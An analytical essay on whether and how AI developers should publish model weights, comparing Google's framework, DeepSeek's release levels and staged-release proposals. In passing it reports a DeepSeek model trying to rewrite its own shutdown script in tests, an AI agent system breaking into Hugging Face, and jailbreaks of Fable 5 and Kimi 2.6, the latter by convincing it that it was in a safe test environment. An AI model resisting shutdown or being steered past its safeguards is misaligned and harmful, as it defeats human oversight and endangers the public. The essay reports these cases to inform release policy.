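At the start of the Framework, Google makes its strongest case that security is a collective problem. It says that adopting certain mitigations itself would effectively reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, since attackers can otherwise turn to the least protected model.

That claim is too strong. It comes closest to being true when the guarded and published models are equally good and attackers know about all of them. If the guarded models are better, the precautions keep the better capability out of reach for as long as the lead lasts. They may also stop careless or impulsive people, who use whatever chatbot they already have and would never set up a model of their own. Google also makes a milder claim that is easier to defend, which is that the social value of these mitigations is "significantly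 reduced" without broad adoption.

How much one company's restraint achieves therefore depends on what other developers do, and since October 2026 several Chinese companies have become more cautious.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek became famous for publishing strong models that anyone could use and adapt, but it was less open about safety. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had tested its models internally, and noted that Chinese companies did not announce such findings. When DeepSeek published V3.2 that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, by Shakeel Hashim, pointed out that the documentation did not mention any safety testing before release. Hashim thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous,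 but worried that such releases would encourage American companies to cut corners and ask, "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?"

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek compares a model with its competitors separately in each area, because a model can rank low overall and still have one worrying skill. The table combines the account of the levels in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* with details from Inc. Russia.

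| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish after its standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, approval by the internal ethics committee and an evaluation without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
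| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis has to establish a sufficient, internally documented safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may not publish |

A red line is a limit on harm that DeepSeek does not want its models to cross. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company takes its categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after mitigation. Inc. Russia says that if DeepSeek can't establish a large enough margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version of the model or restrict some of the model's abilities.

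DeepSeek approves hosted access and published weights separately, so it could offer a model through its website without ever releasing the weights. It says it does not regard openness as a risk in itself, and that the question is usually how to release a model and on what conditions. It has not closed any particular model under the policy. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* contrasts the policy with Russian-language reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, promised at a July 2026 investor meeting to open even the most powerful models, a promise that is now conditional.

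#### What the levels do well

DeepSeek's L1 makes the near-duplicate reply a rule. A model that is weaker than an existing open one in every risk area can't give an attacker a better model than those already available, except perhaps one that is cheaper or easier to run. The extra checks begin at L2, where a release could advance the open frontier and small increases could accumulate. This is a sensible threshold, and clearer than Google's general instruction to consider other public models.

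DeepSeek's separate comparisons with open and closed models are useful because Google makes no such distinction. DeepSeek treats a model that matches the closed leaders as the most serious case. At L3, it allows publication only on the basis of the safety margin, with no equivalent of Google's exception for releases whose benefits outweigh their risks.

DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for open release with the filters of its online service switched off. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, a Concordia AI evaluation found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the hosted service would have understated the rate by more than two thirds.

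However, switching off the service filters is only part of a worst-case test. Before the result could support a safety margin, DeepSeek's evaluators would also need to remove the refusals trained into the model and try to strengthen its dangerous skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

#### What the levels leave open

DeepSeek's levels measure a model against its competitors, so a model's level can change when competitors improve. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on some measure of cyber skill and a new DeepSeek model scores 62, which puts it at L2. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though its capabilities haven't changed. Its marginal risk has fallen, so the lower level is reasonable if marginal risk is the standard. But red-line analysis starts only at L2, so DeepSeek could publish a model that crosses a red line without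 that analysis because another company's model had already crossed it.

Such a model would trigger a fixed threshold like Google's CCL, although Google could then accept the release on similar grounds. The most protective arrangement would combine the two companies' rules, so that a developer first tested its model against a fixed danger level and then compared the risk only with rival models that people could download.

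DeepSeek also has to judge for itself where the red lines are and how large a margin is enough. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on the emerging international discussion. It records the margin internally, so outsiders may be unable to check it. Google's open-release decisions have the same weakness.

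The wider record gives little reason to trust unpublished assessments. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of the 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies. Some of the others were probably too weak to need much testing, and companies may have tested more than they disclosed. DeepSeek's policy will be easier to trust once the company publishes results for a model at L2 or L3.

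### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have done

Other Chinese companies have limited some models, mostly over cyber risk. Alibaba announced the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series but did not publish the full version's weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Ding and Anderson describe these models as having weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones. Z.AI warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

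These measures differ in how long they are likely to last. Alibaba keeps control of its strongest model and can change its safeguards or withdraw it. Z.AI's warnings give defenders time to prepare, and altering the model can't undo that, but only organisations that act on the warnings benefit. If people can download Tencent's and Moonshot's models, the companies' changes have to survive fine-tuning, and the experiments on protecting weights give little reason to expect that for cyber skills. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae, but the protection may not last.

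Offensive and defensive skills also overlap. Infobae describes the improved defensive functions as the ability to detect flaws in software, which attackers need too. A developer comparing its model with Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro should therefore test the modified versions itself, because a company's statement that it has reduced a model's offensive skills may not hold after a few days of further training.

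Chinese regulators have been moving in the same direction. In September 2025, the standards body TC260 issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and about weapons of mass destruction. Experts from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework, but it is not binding. According to Actualno, a third version in September 2026 included the first official warning that the most powerful models could get round their protections and resist being shut down.

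On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or prohibit. Ding and Anderson report that the draft would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. If the government adopts the draft and counts publishing weights on an international website as export, Chinese developers could lose the choice to release their strongest models. The purpose is at least partly strategic. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Bloomberg that the Chinese government increasingly sees these capabilities as assets worth controlling.

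### Whether rivals will release anyway

None of these policies affects the models that people have already downloaded. If an existing open model is as good as Google's at a dangerous task, Google's release adds little risk, whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba decides next. Transformer draws a comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that its distributors eventually withdrew after researchers discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material, but copies still circulate widely.

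The policies do weaken arguments based on future releases. Suppose again that making some capability public would raise the chance of a severe attack by 3 percentage points a year, and let q be the probability that a rival publishes an equivalent model at about the same time whatever Google does. Withholding Google's model then removes about (1 − q) × 3 points of risk. That is 0.3 points if Google is 90% sure that a rival will publish, and 1.5 points if the rivals' new policies reduce its confidence to 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the estimate of q, which a company that wants to release its model has an interest in overestimating.

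Before October 2026, a developer could put q close to 1 for most capabilities because the Chinese companies published nearly everything. That value is now hard to justify for cyber skills at the frontier, where Alibaba has withheld a flagship model and DeepSeek has made publication conditional. It is still fairly reasonable for models at or just above the current open frontier, since DeepSeek can publish at L2 after extra checks. There is less evidence for biology. DeepSeek's policy covers it, but the measures at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were about cyber attacks. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become able to do harm in cyber security, and "soon" in biology.

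Voluntary policies can also change quickly. DeepSeek went from a reported promise to open everything to a conditional policy in about five months, and commercial pressure could reverse that. A company that published its weights because it doubted a rival's restraint could not take them back if the rival did hold back. It makes more sense to wait for the rival's release and then compare the models, unless the delay would do serious harm.

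A developer also has to consider how its release would affect other developers. DeepSeek's L1 and L2 depend on the strongest open-weight model available, whoever published it. If Google released a model well ahead of the current open leaders, some DeepSeek models that now need red-line analysis and committee approval would fall to L1, where they would need neither. Google could then cite DeepSeek's models as comparable when it assessed its next release. The level of danger that both companies accept would keep rising, even though each was following its own rules.

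## Weighing benefits against a release that cannot be recalled

If Google compares its model with those already public and finds that a release would still add real risk, it could turn to the open-release exception in its Framework and argue that the benefits outweigh that risk. The Framework doesn't define those benefits, so the obvious starting point is the benefits people usually claim for open weights. Google then has to weigh them against the drawback of being unable to recall the model.

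### What people gain from open weights

Lower prices are the easiest benefit to measure. Once a developer publishes weights, any company with servers can run the model and sell access to it. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. That is the company's own figure, and savings elsewhere may be smaller. Demand is broad, though. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey of founders linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half used open-weight models in their products.

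Privacy and control matter most to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. It can also keep using the same version for years, which helps if it has to explain a past decision to an auditor. The security researcher Niels Provos makes this point about fixed versions in an essay that Noqta summarises.

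Researchers need to see inside a model to study some kinds of failure. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without direct access to open weights, researchers would not have learned how shallow refusals are. One group found, for example, that refusal in language models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which anyone with the weights can remove. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that weights alone are a limited research tool and that science needs models whose developers also publish the training data and code.

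The political benefit of releasing weights is the hardest to measure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If only a few companies hold capable models, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Publishing weights limits that power, although few people own the hardware needed to run the largest models.

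A developer should measure these benefits against the same baseline as the risks. If Google argues that its model adds little danger because a rival's equally capable model is already public, then people can already get much of the price, privacy and research benefit from the rival's model too. Counting every benefit of open models but only the added risk of Google's model would bias the decision towards release.

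Some benefits would remain after the comparison. A Google model might run on cheaper machines, work better in some languages or resist attack better than its rivals. The Manhattan Institute cites US government tests in which software agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two closed American models. OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so a carefully made open model can be better than what people would otherwise download.

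It also matters whether the benefit requires a dangerous model. A translation company or a school would usually be served just as well by an open model below every capability level. The exception is a benefit that depends on the abilities that put the model above a threshold, and defence is the most plausible example.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others responded on 24 July with an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

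The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that developers lose control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, while many people can examine an open model and improve its safeguards.

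Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, when the letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. In a post published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

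He disagrees about safety. He thinks it is at least as likely that open weights will make safeguards harder to develop, and that broad access will help attackers more than defenders. For example, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. He thinks these tests should settle whether open models pose an increased risk.

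The two sides are closer than their public quarrel suggested. Neither wants to ban open weights as a category, and both accept that a release is permanent. They disagree about timing, with the signatories favouring protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and Amodei wanting evidence before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm can be reasonable for a hosted model, since the provider can react, but once weights are published, proof of harm comes too late to affect the decision to release them.

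Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei left readers to infer what follows. If every leading open model failed the tests he proposes, and failure meant no release, the effect at the frontier would be close to the ban he says he opposes.

Google's signature on the letter doesn't contradict its Framework, which allows open release in principle. The letter is addressed to policymakers and is about what governments should prohibit, so it gives little guidance on whether a company should publish a particular model that has reached a CCL. Its claim that openness makes AI safer is in some tension with Google's warning that people with the weights may be able to remove any safeguard. A reviewer inside Google who cited that claim would have to explain why it outweighs the warning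 for the model under review.

### How Hugging Face used an open model in its defence

The strongest recent evidence for the defensive benefit comes from *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, the main site where people share open models. It describes an attack in which an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the site processed data, then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Investigators later traced the attack to agents from OpenAI.

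The security team used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but its requests contained large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It reported that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

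Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from this incident that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His company's business depends on open models, but the incident supports part of his argument. An investigator cannot wait during an attack for a provider to review a blocked request, and a small organisation may never get onto a provider's list of trusted defenders.

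The case is weaker support for publishing a model at a cyber CCL. The team needed a model that would read attack code without refusing, not the model most capable of attacks, and GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough. A less capable open model, with refusals relaxed for defensive work, might also have worked. Providers could also approve hospitals, utilities and security teams for access before an emergency, though the customer's data would still leave its own systems unless the provider ran the model there.

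Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A developer can help defenders follow this advice by publishing a model made for defence, without publishing all its models.

### What a developer cannot undo

An incident from 2026 shows what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. In June, the US government received reports of a jailbreak that bypassed safeguards on cyber tasks in Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to that model and to Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July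 with additional safeguards. The episode was chaotic for customers, but it took under three weeks to withdraw the model over a suspected flaw, repair it and return it to service.

The other incident concerned Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Researchers at the security company Mindgard altered the model's system instructions, which set the rules for its replies, and persuaded it that it was running in a safe test environment. They told CBS News that it then produced dangerous material on bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and said it had heard nothing back. Anyone with a private copy can write its system instructions, and even a quick fix would have reached only Moonshot's own service and people who chose to download a new version.

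Old copies of ordinary software also remain in use, but users usually have a reason to update because a security patch protects their own computers. When a model's flaw is that it helps with attacks, the attacker is the one who would have to install the correction. A patch can still work for flaws that hurt the user, such as weakness against hijacking, if the user hears about it. The unchanging versions that auditors like also preserve every defect.

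People quickly copy and modify released weights. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries there under "abliterated", the usual label for models whose refusals someone has removed. If Alibaba found a dangerous ability in an early Qwen model, it would have no list of who holds the model and no way to reach the altered versions on private machines.

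A provider that releases a model's weights can also no longer see how the model is misused. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers using hosted models have had to hide from the provider and risk having their methods, goals and targets exposed to defenders. An attacker with a capable open model doesn't have that worry. Account bans matter here partly because they stop a user and partly because the investigation behind them warns everyone else.

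The permanence of a release can also be a benefit, and supporters of open weights rely heavily on this argument. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Provos cites the overnight loss of Fable 5 as an example of this risk, which downloaded models avoid because no government can withdraw them from users. This protects a business in Paris, but it also protects criminals, and nobody has found a way to let governments withdraw a model from dangerous users without also letting them withdraw it from honest ones.

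### Controls that remain after publication

Licences mostly influence people who would have behaved lawfully anyway. A large company will usually comply with the terms, so a licence can keep a model out of certain products or require a firm to credit the developer. The developer has grounds to sue a known user who breaks the terms, but can do little about an anonymous one. Many developers place few limits on use. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, against 29% of American ones. A developer can tighten the terms later, as Moonshot did between Kimi K2 and K3 (RedMonk, 2026), but the stricter licence covers only the new model.

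A hosting site can take down a model, which makes it harder to find and deters casual users. This is worth doing when someone uploads a version trained for a harmful purpose, before many people have it. Removal does little once a model is popular, as the withdrawal of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

Open models are easier to control when companies host them for paying customers. Many users lack the hardware for the largest models and rent access instead, and a host can filter requests, close accounts or drop the model. Governments can also put pressure on hosts. In July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Such pressure works best on very large models and has little effect on a small one that runs on a desktop computer. It would also deprive lawful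 customers of the model while a well-equipped attacker kept using it.

Export controls work mainly before publication. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that in January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a licensing requirement for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already "published", so a developer could avoid it by releasing them openly. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

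China's draft controls of October 2026 take the opposite approach. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that they would cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The restrictions would not apply to access through an API or website. If adopted, these rules could stop the next release, but they could not retrieve Kimi K3 from anyone who has already downloaded it.

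Governments can also prosecute people for what they do with a model, a policy the Atlantic Council prefers to restricting the technology itself. Prosecution suits fraud and ordinary hacking, where investigators can often find the culprit and a court can impose a proportionate punishment, but it is a poor main defence against an attack that kills thousands of people.

### An invented example of waiting a year

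An example with invented numbers helps show how much weight permanence deserves. Suppose an open release is worth 100 a year to society and a closed service is worth 70, and consider two years. With probability p, the model has a danger that comes to light in its first year of use. If the weights are out, the danger causes 5,000 in harm, though people go on using the model. If the developer can withdraw access, the harm is 200, and the second year yields no benefit because the service has closed.

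A developer that publishes now gets 100 in each year and bears the full cost if the danger appears:

value of releasing now = 200 − 5,000p

A developer that runs a closed service for a year gets 70. If nothing goes wrong, it publishes and gets 100 in the second year. If the danger appears, it loses that 100 and pays 200:

value of waiting = 70 + 100(1 − p) − 200p = 170 − 300p

Waiting gives up 30 in every case and saves 4,700 if there is a danger, so it is better when p, the probability of danger, is above 30/4,700, or about 0.6%. At 1%, releasing is worth 150 and waiting 167. At 0.5%, releasing is worth 175 and waiting 168.5.

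The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better when p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| The danger costs 500 with open weights instead of 5,000 | 15% |
| Rivals' models would cause 80% of the open-release harm anyway | 4.3% |
| The same, and rivals also supply 80% of the extra benefit of openness | 0.8% |
| A year of closed service reveals the danger only half the time | 1.3% |
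| The delay costs defenders a further 50 | 1.7% |

Once rivals' models are counted, the release adds only 1,000 of the 5,000 in harm, so a developer can justify publishing at a much higher probability of danger. But if those models already give people 80% of what openness adds, an open release is worth only 76 a year, compared with 70 for the closed service. The highest probability of danger at which release is justified then falls about fivefold, almost to its original level.

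The row on harm is the most important one for Google. A model that can do little damage should usually be released immediately, since waiting a year would waste most of its advantage. Waiting is justified when the possible harm is far larger than the yearly benefit, and a CCL is meant to identify roughly that level of harm. A company can't measure a probability as small as 0.6%, so a reviewer who wanted to release a model at a CCL would be relying on a belief that no test could confirm.

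The example leaves out several things that could matter. The 50 in the table is only a guess at the value of the time lost by defenders who need the model, and the loss could be much larger if attackers already have a comparable one. A year is also a long time when open models trail closed ones by only a few months. Others may have overtaken the developer's model by the time the developer publishes it, which would reduce both the harm and the value of the release. Two years is a short horizon as well, since copies stay in use afterwards and can continue to do both good and harm.

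It also treats 100 points of benefit from cheaper software as equal to 100 points of harm to bystanders. That is a moral choice, and many people would give the harm more weight.

### Opening a model in stages

Delaying a release is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime. That is the idea behind staged release, which Thinking Machines Lab set out on 31 July 2026. The company's policy is to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports.

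A release might begin with access through an API for a small group, then widen to the public under monitoring, and eventually reach open weights. Thinking Machines describes what different kinds of access are for:

- Defenders get early access so that they can find weaknesses and patch their systems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave first to a small group of trusted organisations.
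- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the provider's servers to build protective tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's inner workings to study how it fails.
- The public uses a monitored version, which shows the developer what people try to do with it before the controls come off.

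Fine-tuning on the provider's servers falls between an ordinary API and published weights. Users can adapt the model with their own data, but the provider can still monitor their use and cut off their access. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than a plain API. It runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this middle stage of the path it recommends.

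Some stages of a staged release reveal more than others about what would happen once the weights are public. A monitored chatbot shows which harmful requests people make, but someone planning a serious attack has good reason to wait for the weights. A year without serious misuse on a hosted service is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Fine-tuning access comes closer to the conditions after release, and worst-case testing comes closer still. If the closed period would reveal only a quarter of the dangers, the threshold in the invented example rises to about 2.6%, and waiting becomes much less useful. A developer that adopts staged release should be able to say which danger each stage would reveal.

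#### How the company judged Inkling

Thinking Machines applied similar reasoning to Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in July. Neither is among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of running and customising it, might make a harmful skill easier to use. This is better than comparing test scores alone, because a model can add risk by being easier to use.

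Thinking Machines tested the models' dangerous knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. It also tested for broader misuse and used harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case abilities. Its internal results were in line with those of other open models, and it concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

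The process was thorough for models of this strength, particularly in combining outside testers with adversarial fine-tuning. But the company judged Inkling against a baseline that other developers' releases had already raised, so the finding is weak evidence about total risk. The company also published the policy about two weeks after releasing Inkling, so the policy explains an easier kind of decision that the company had already made.

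GLM-5.3 is a harder case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Z.AI reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In mid-August, Axios described a stage in which only Z.AI's partners had access, and the weights were public before the end of the month. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in late September that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its judgement needs independent confirmation. Still, a few weeks gives hospitals and small companies very little time to learn of a flaw and fix it, and a stage that short may mostly protect the partners who took part.

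### Who decides when the world is ready

Under a staged policy, a private company decides when defenders are ready and when the rest of the world gets the weights. Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled the questions that would constrain these decisions: what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the choice, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether society is prepared. It plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping, but until then outsiders cannot tell whether it is deciding carefully or doing what is convenient.

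Companies can err by withholding weights for too long or by releasing them too soon. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 but kept GPT-3 closed. RedMonk notes that Meta promised to open its Muse Spark model but had not done so by early September 2026. Delay can suit a company that sells access to its model, so "not yet ready" can become a permanent answer. Companies can just as easily rush through the stages of release when they want developers to adopt their model before a rival's.

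Commercial interest affects nearly everyone in this argument. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many safety concerns are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. The letter's signatories include chip makers, cloud companies and firms that build products on open models, all of which profit when more people run them. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. These motives don't settle who is right, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check.

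Handing the decision to a government would also bring problems. The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an unpublished Commerce Department letter, and Harvard Law Review points out that it left open whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export at all. A regulator with that much discretion could block a harmless model for political reasons, or clear a dangerous one because the country wants to compete with China.

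The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Together, the evaluation and the schedule would make it harder to publish carelessly or delay indefinitely. The proposal's weak point is that the evaluator would face pressure to pass a model when the date arrived. The institute also concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

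Google could adopt the useful part of this without a change in the law. Before invoking the open-release exception, it could publish the criteria for each stage and the minimum closed period, and let an outside body decide whether the model had met them. Google's two conditions for accepting a risk currently require no closed period before open release.

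## Google's Gemma 4 release taken through the steps

Google publishes open-weight models under the name Gemma and keeps its stronger Gemini models on its own servers. It released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. The release makes a good test case because the same company wrote the capability thresholds, trained the model and decided to publish it. Nothing Google has published suggests that Gemma 4 reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), but outsiders can check how much evidence the company gave for each step of its decision.

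### Four generations of Gemma

In *Gemma* (2024), Google introduced models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. It wrote that it could not stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, although its terms of use prohibited this, and that an open model lacks the filters a company can run behind an API. It called the release irreversible and said that as capabilities advanced, it might test for longer, stagger its releases or offer other kinds of access.

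The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, up from 27 billion in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Google published four sizes of Gemma 4 in April and added a 12-billion-parameter model in June. It designed the smallest models for phones and the larger ones for consumer graphics cards and workstations. *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on Google's open-source blog, reported more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 variants made by users. In August, Google announced that downloads had reached a billion.

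| | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 27 billion | 27 billion | 31 billion |
| Licence | Google's own terms | Google's own terms | Google's own terms | Apache 2.0 |
| Published tests of dangerous abilities | None, only general safety benchmarks | Cyber attacks, CBRN knowledge, self-proliferation, persuasion | CBRN knowledge | None, only general content-safety tests |
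| Google's view of the added risk | Negligible, given larger systems people could already use | Negligible, given larger open models | Negligible, given larger open models | No statement |

Google's models became much more capable over these two years, while its reporting on their dangerous abilities peaked with Gemma 2 and then shrank.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google compared its largest open model with its closed ones. Gemma 2 solved 34 of the 76 capture-the-flag challenges in a public set, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. On Google's own harder set of 13, Gemma 2 solved 1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 4. Google also tested self-proliferation, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. Gemma 2 completed none of the ten challenges from start to finish. In experiments with human participants, it built rapport well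 but was no better than the Gemini models at persuading people to act against their interests.

These figures show roughly how far the open model trailed the closed one in each area. OpenAI's researchers later described the 2024 Gemma reporting as based on refusal rates, which is more accurate for the first generation than the second. However, Google did not describe removing Gemma 2's refusals before these tests, so they were not worst-case tests.

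Google did less for Gemma 3. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it adopted a rule of thumb that thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones, and it reserved in-depth tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. It made one exception for knowledge of CBRN hazards, which it tested with multiple-choice questions because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than its predecessors. Google concluded that the model's knowledge was low but published no scores. Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure, but they did address one of the dangers in the Framework.

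Google reports no such test for Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, 2026), published in July, describes automated and human tests of whether the models follow Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Dangerous content includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so a request for help with a weapon might count. But the tests measure how often a model breaks the policies, not how useful its answers would be to an attacker. The team reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size and large improvements over Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind's model card repeats these findings. Neither document contains a result for any CCL, for CBRN knowledge or for cyber attacks.

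The reason Google gave for testing Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge applies more strongly to Gemma 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 42.4% and the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3%. On a set of hard command-line tasks, the score rose from 4% to 36%. Some of the improvement probably comes from Gemma 4's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, but an attacker would have that mode too.

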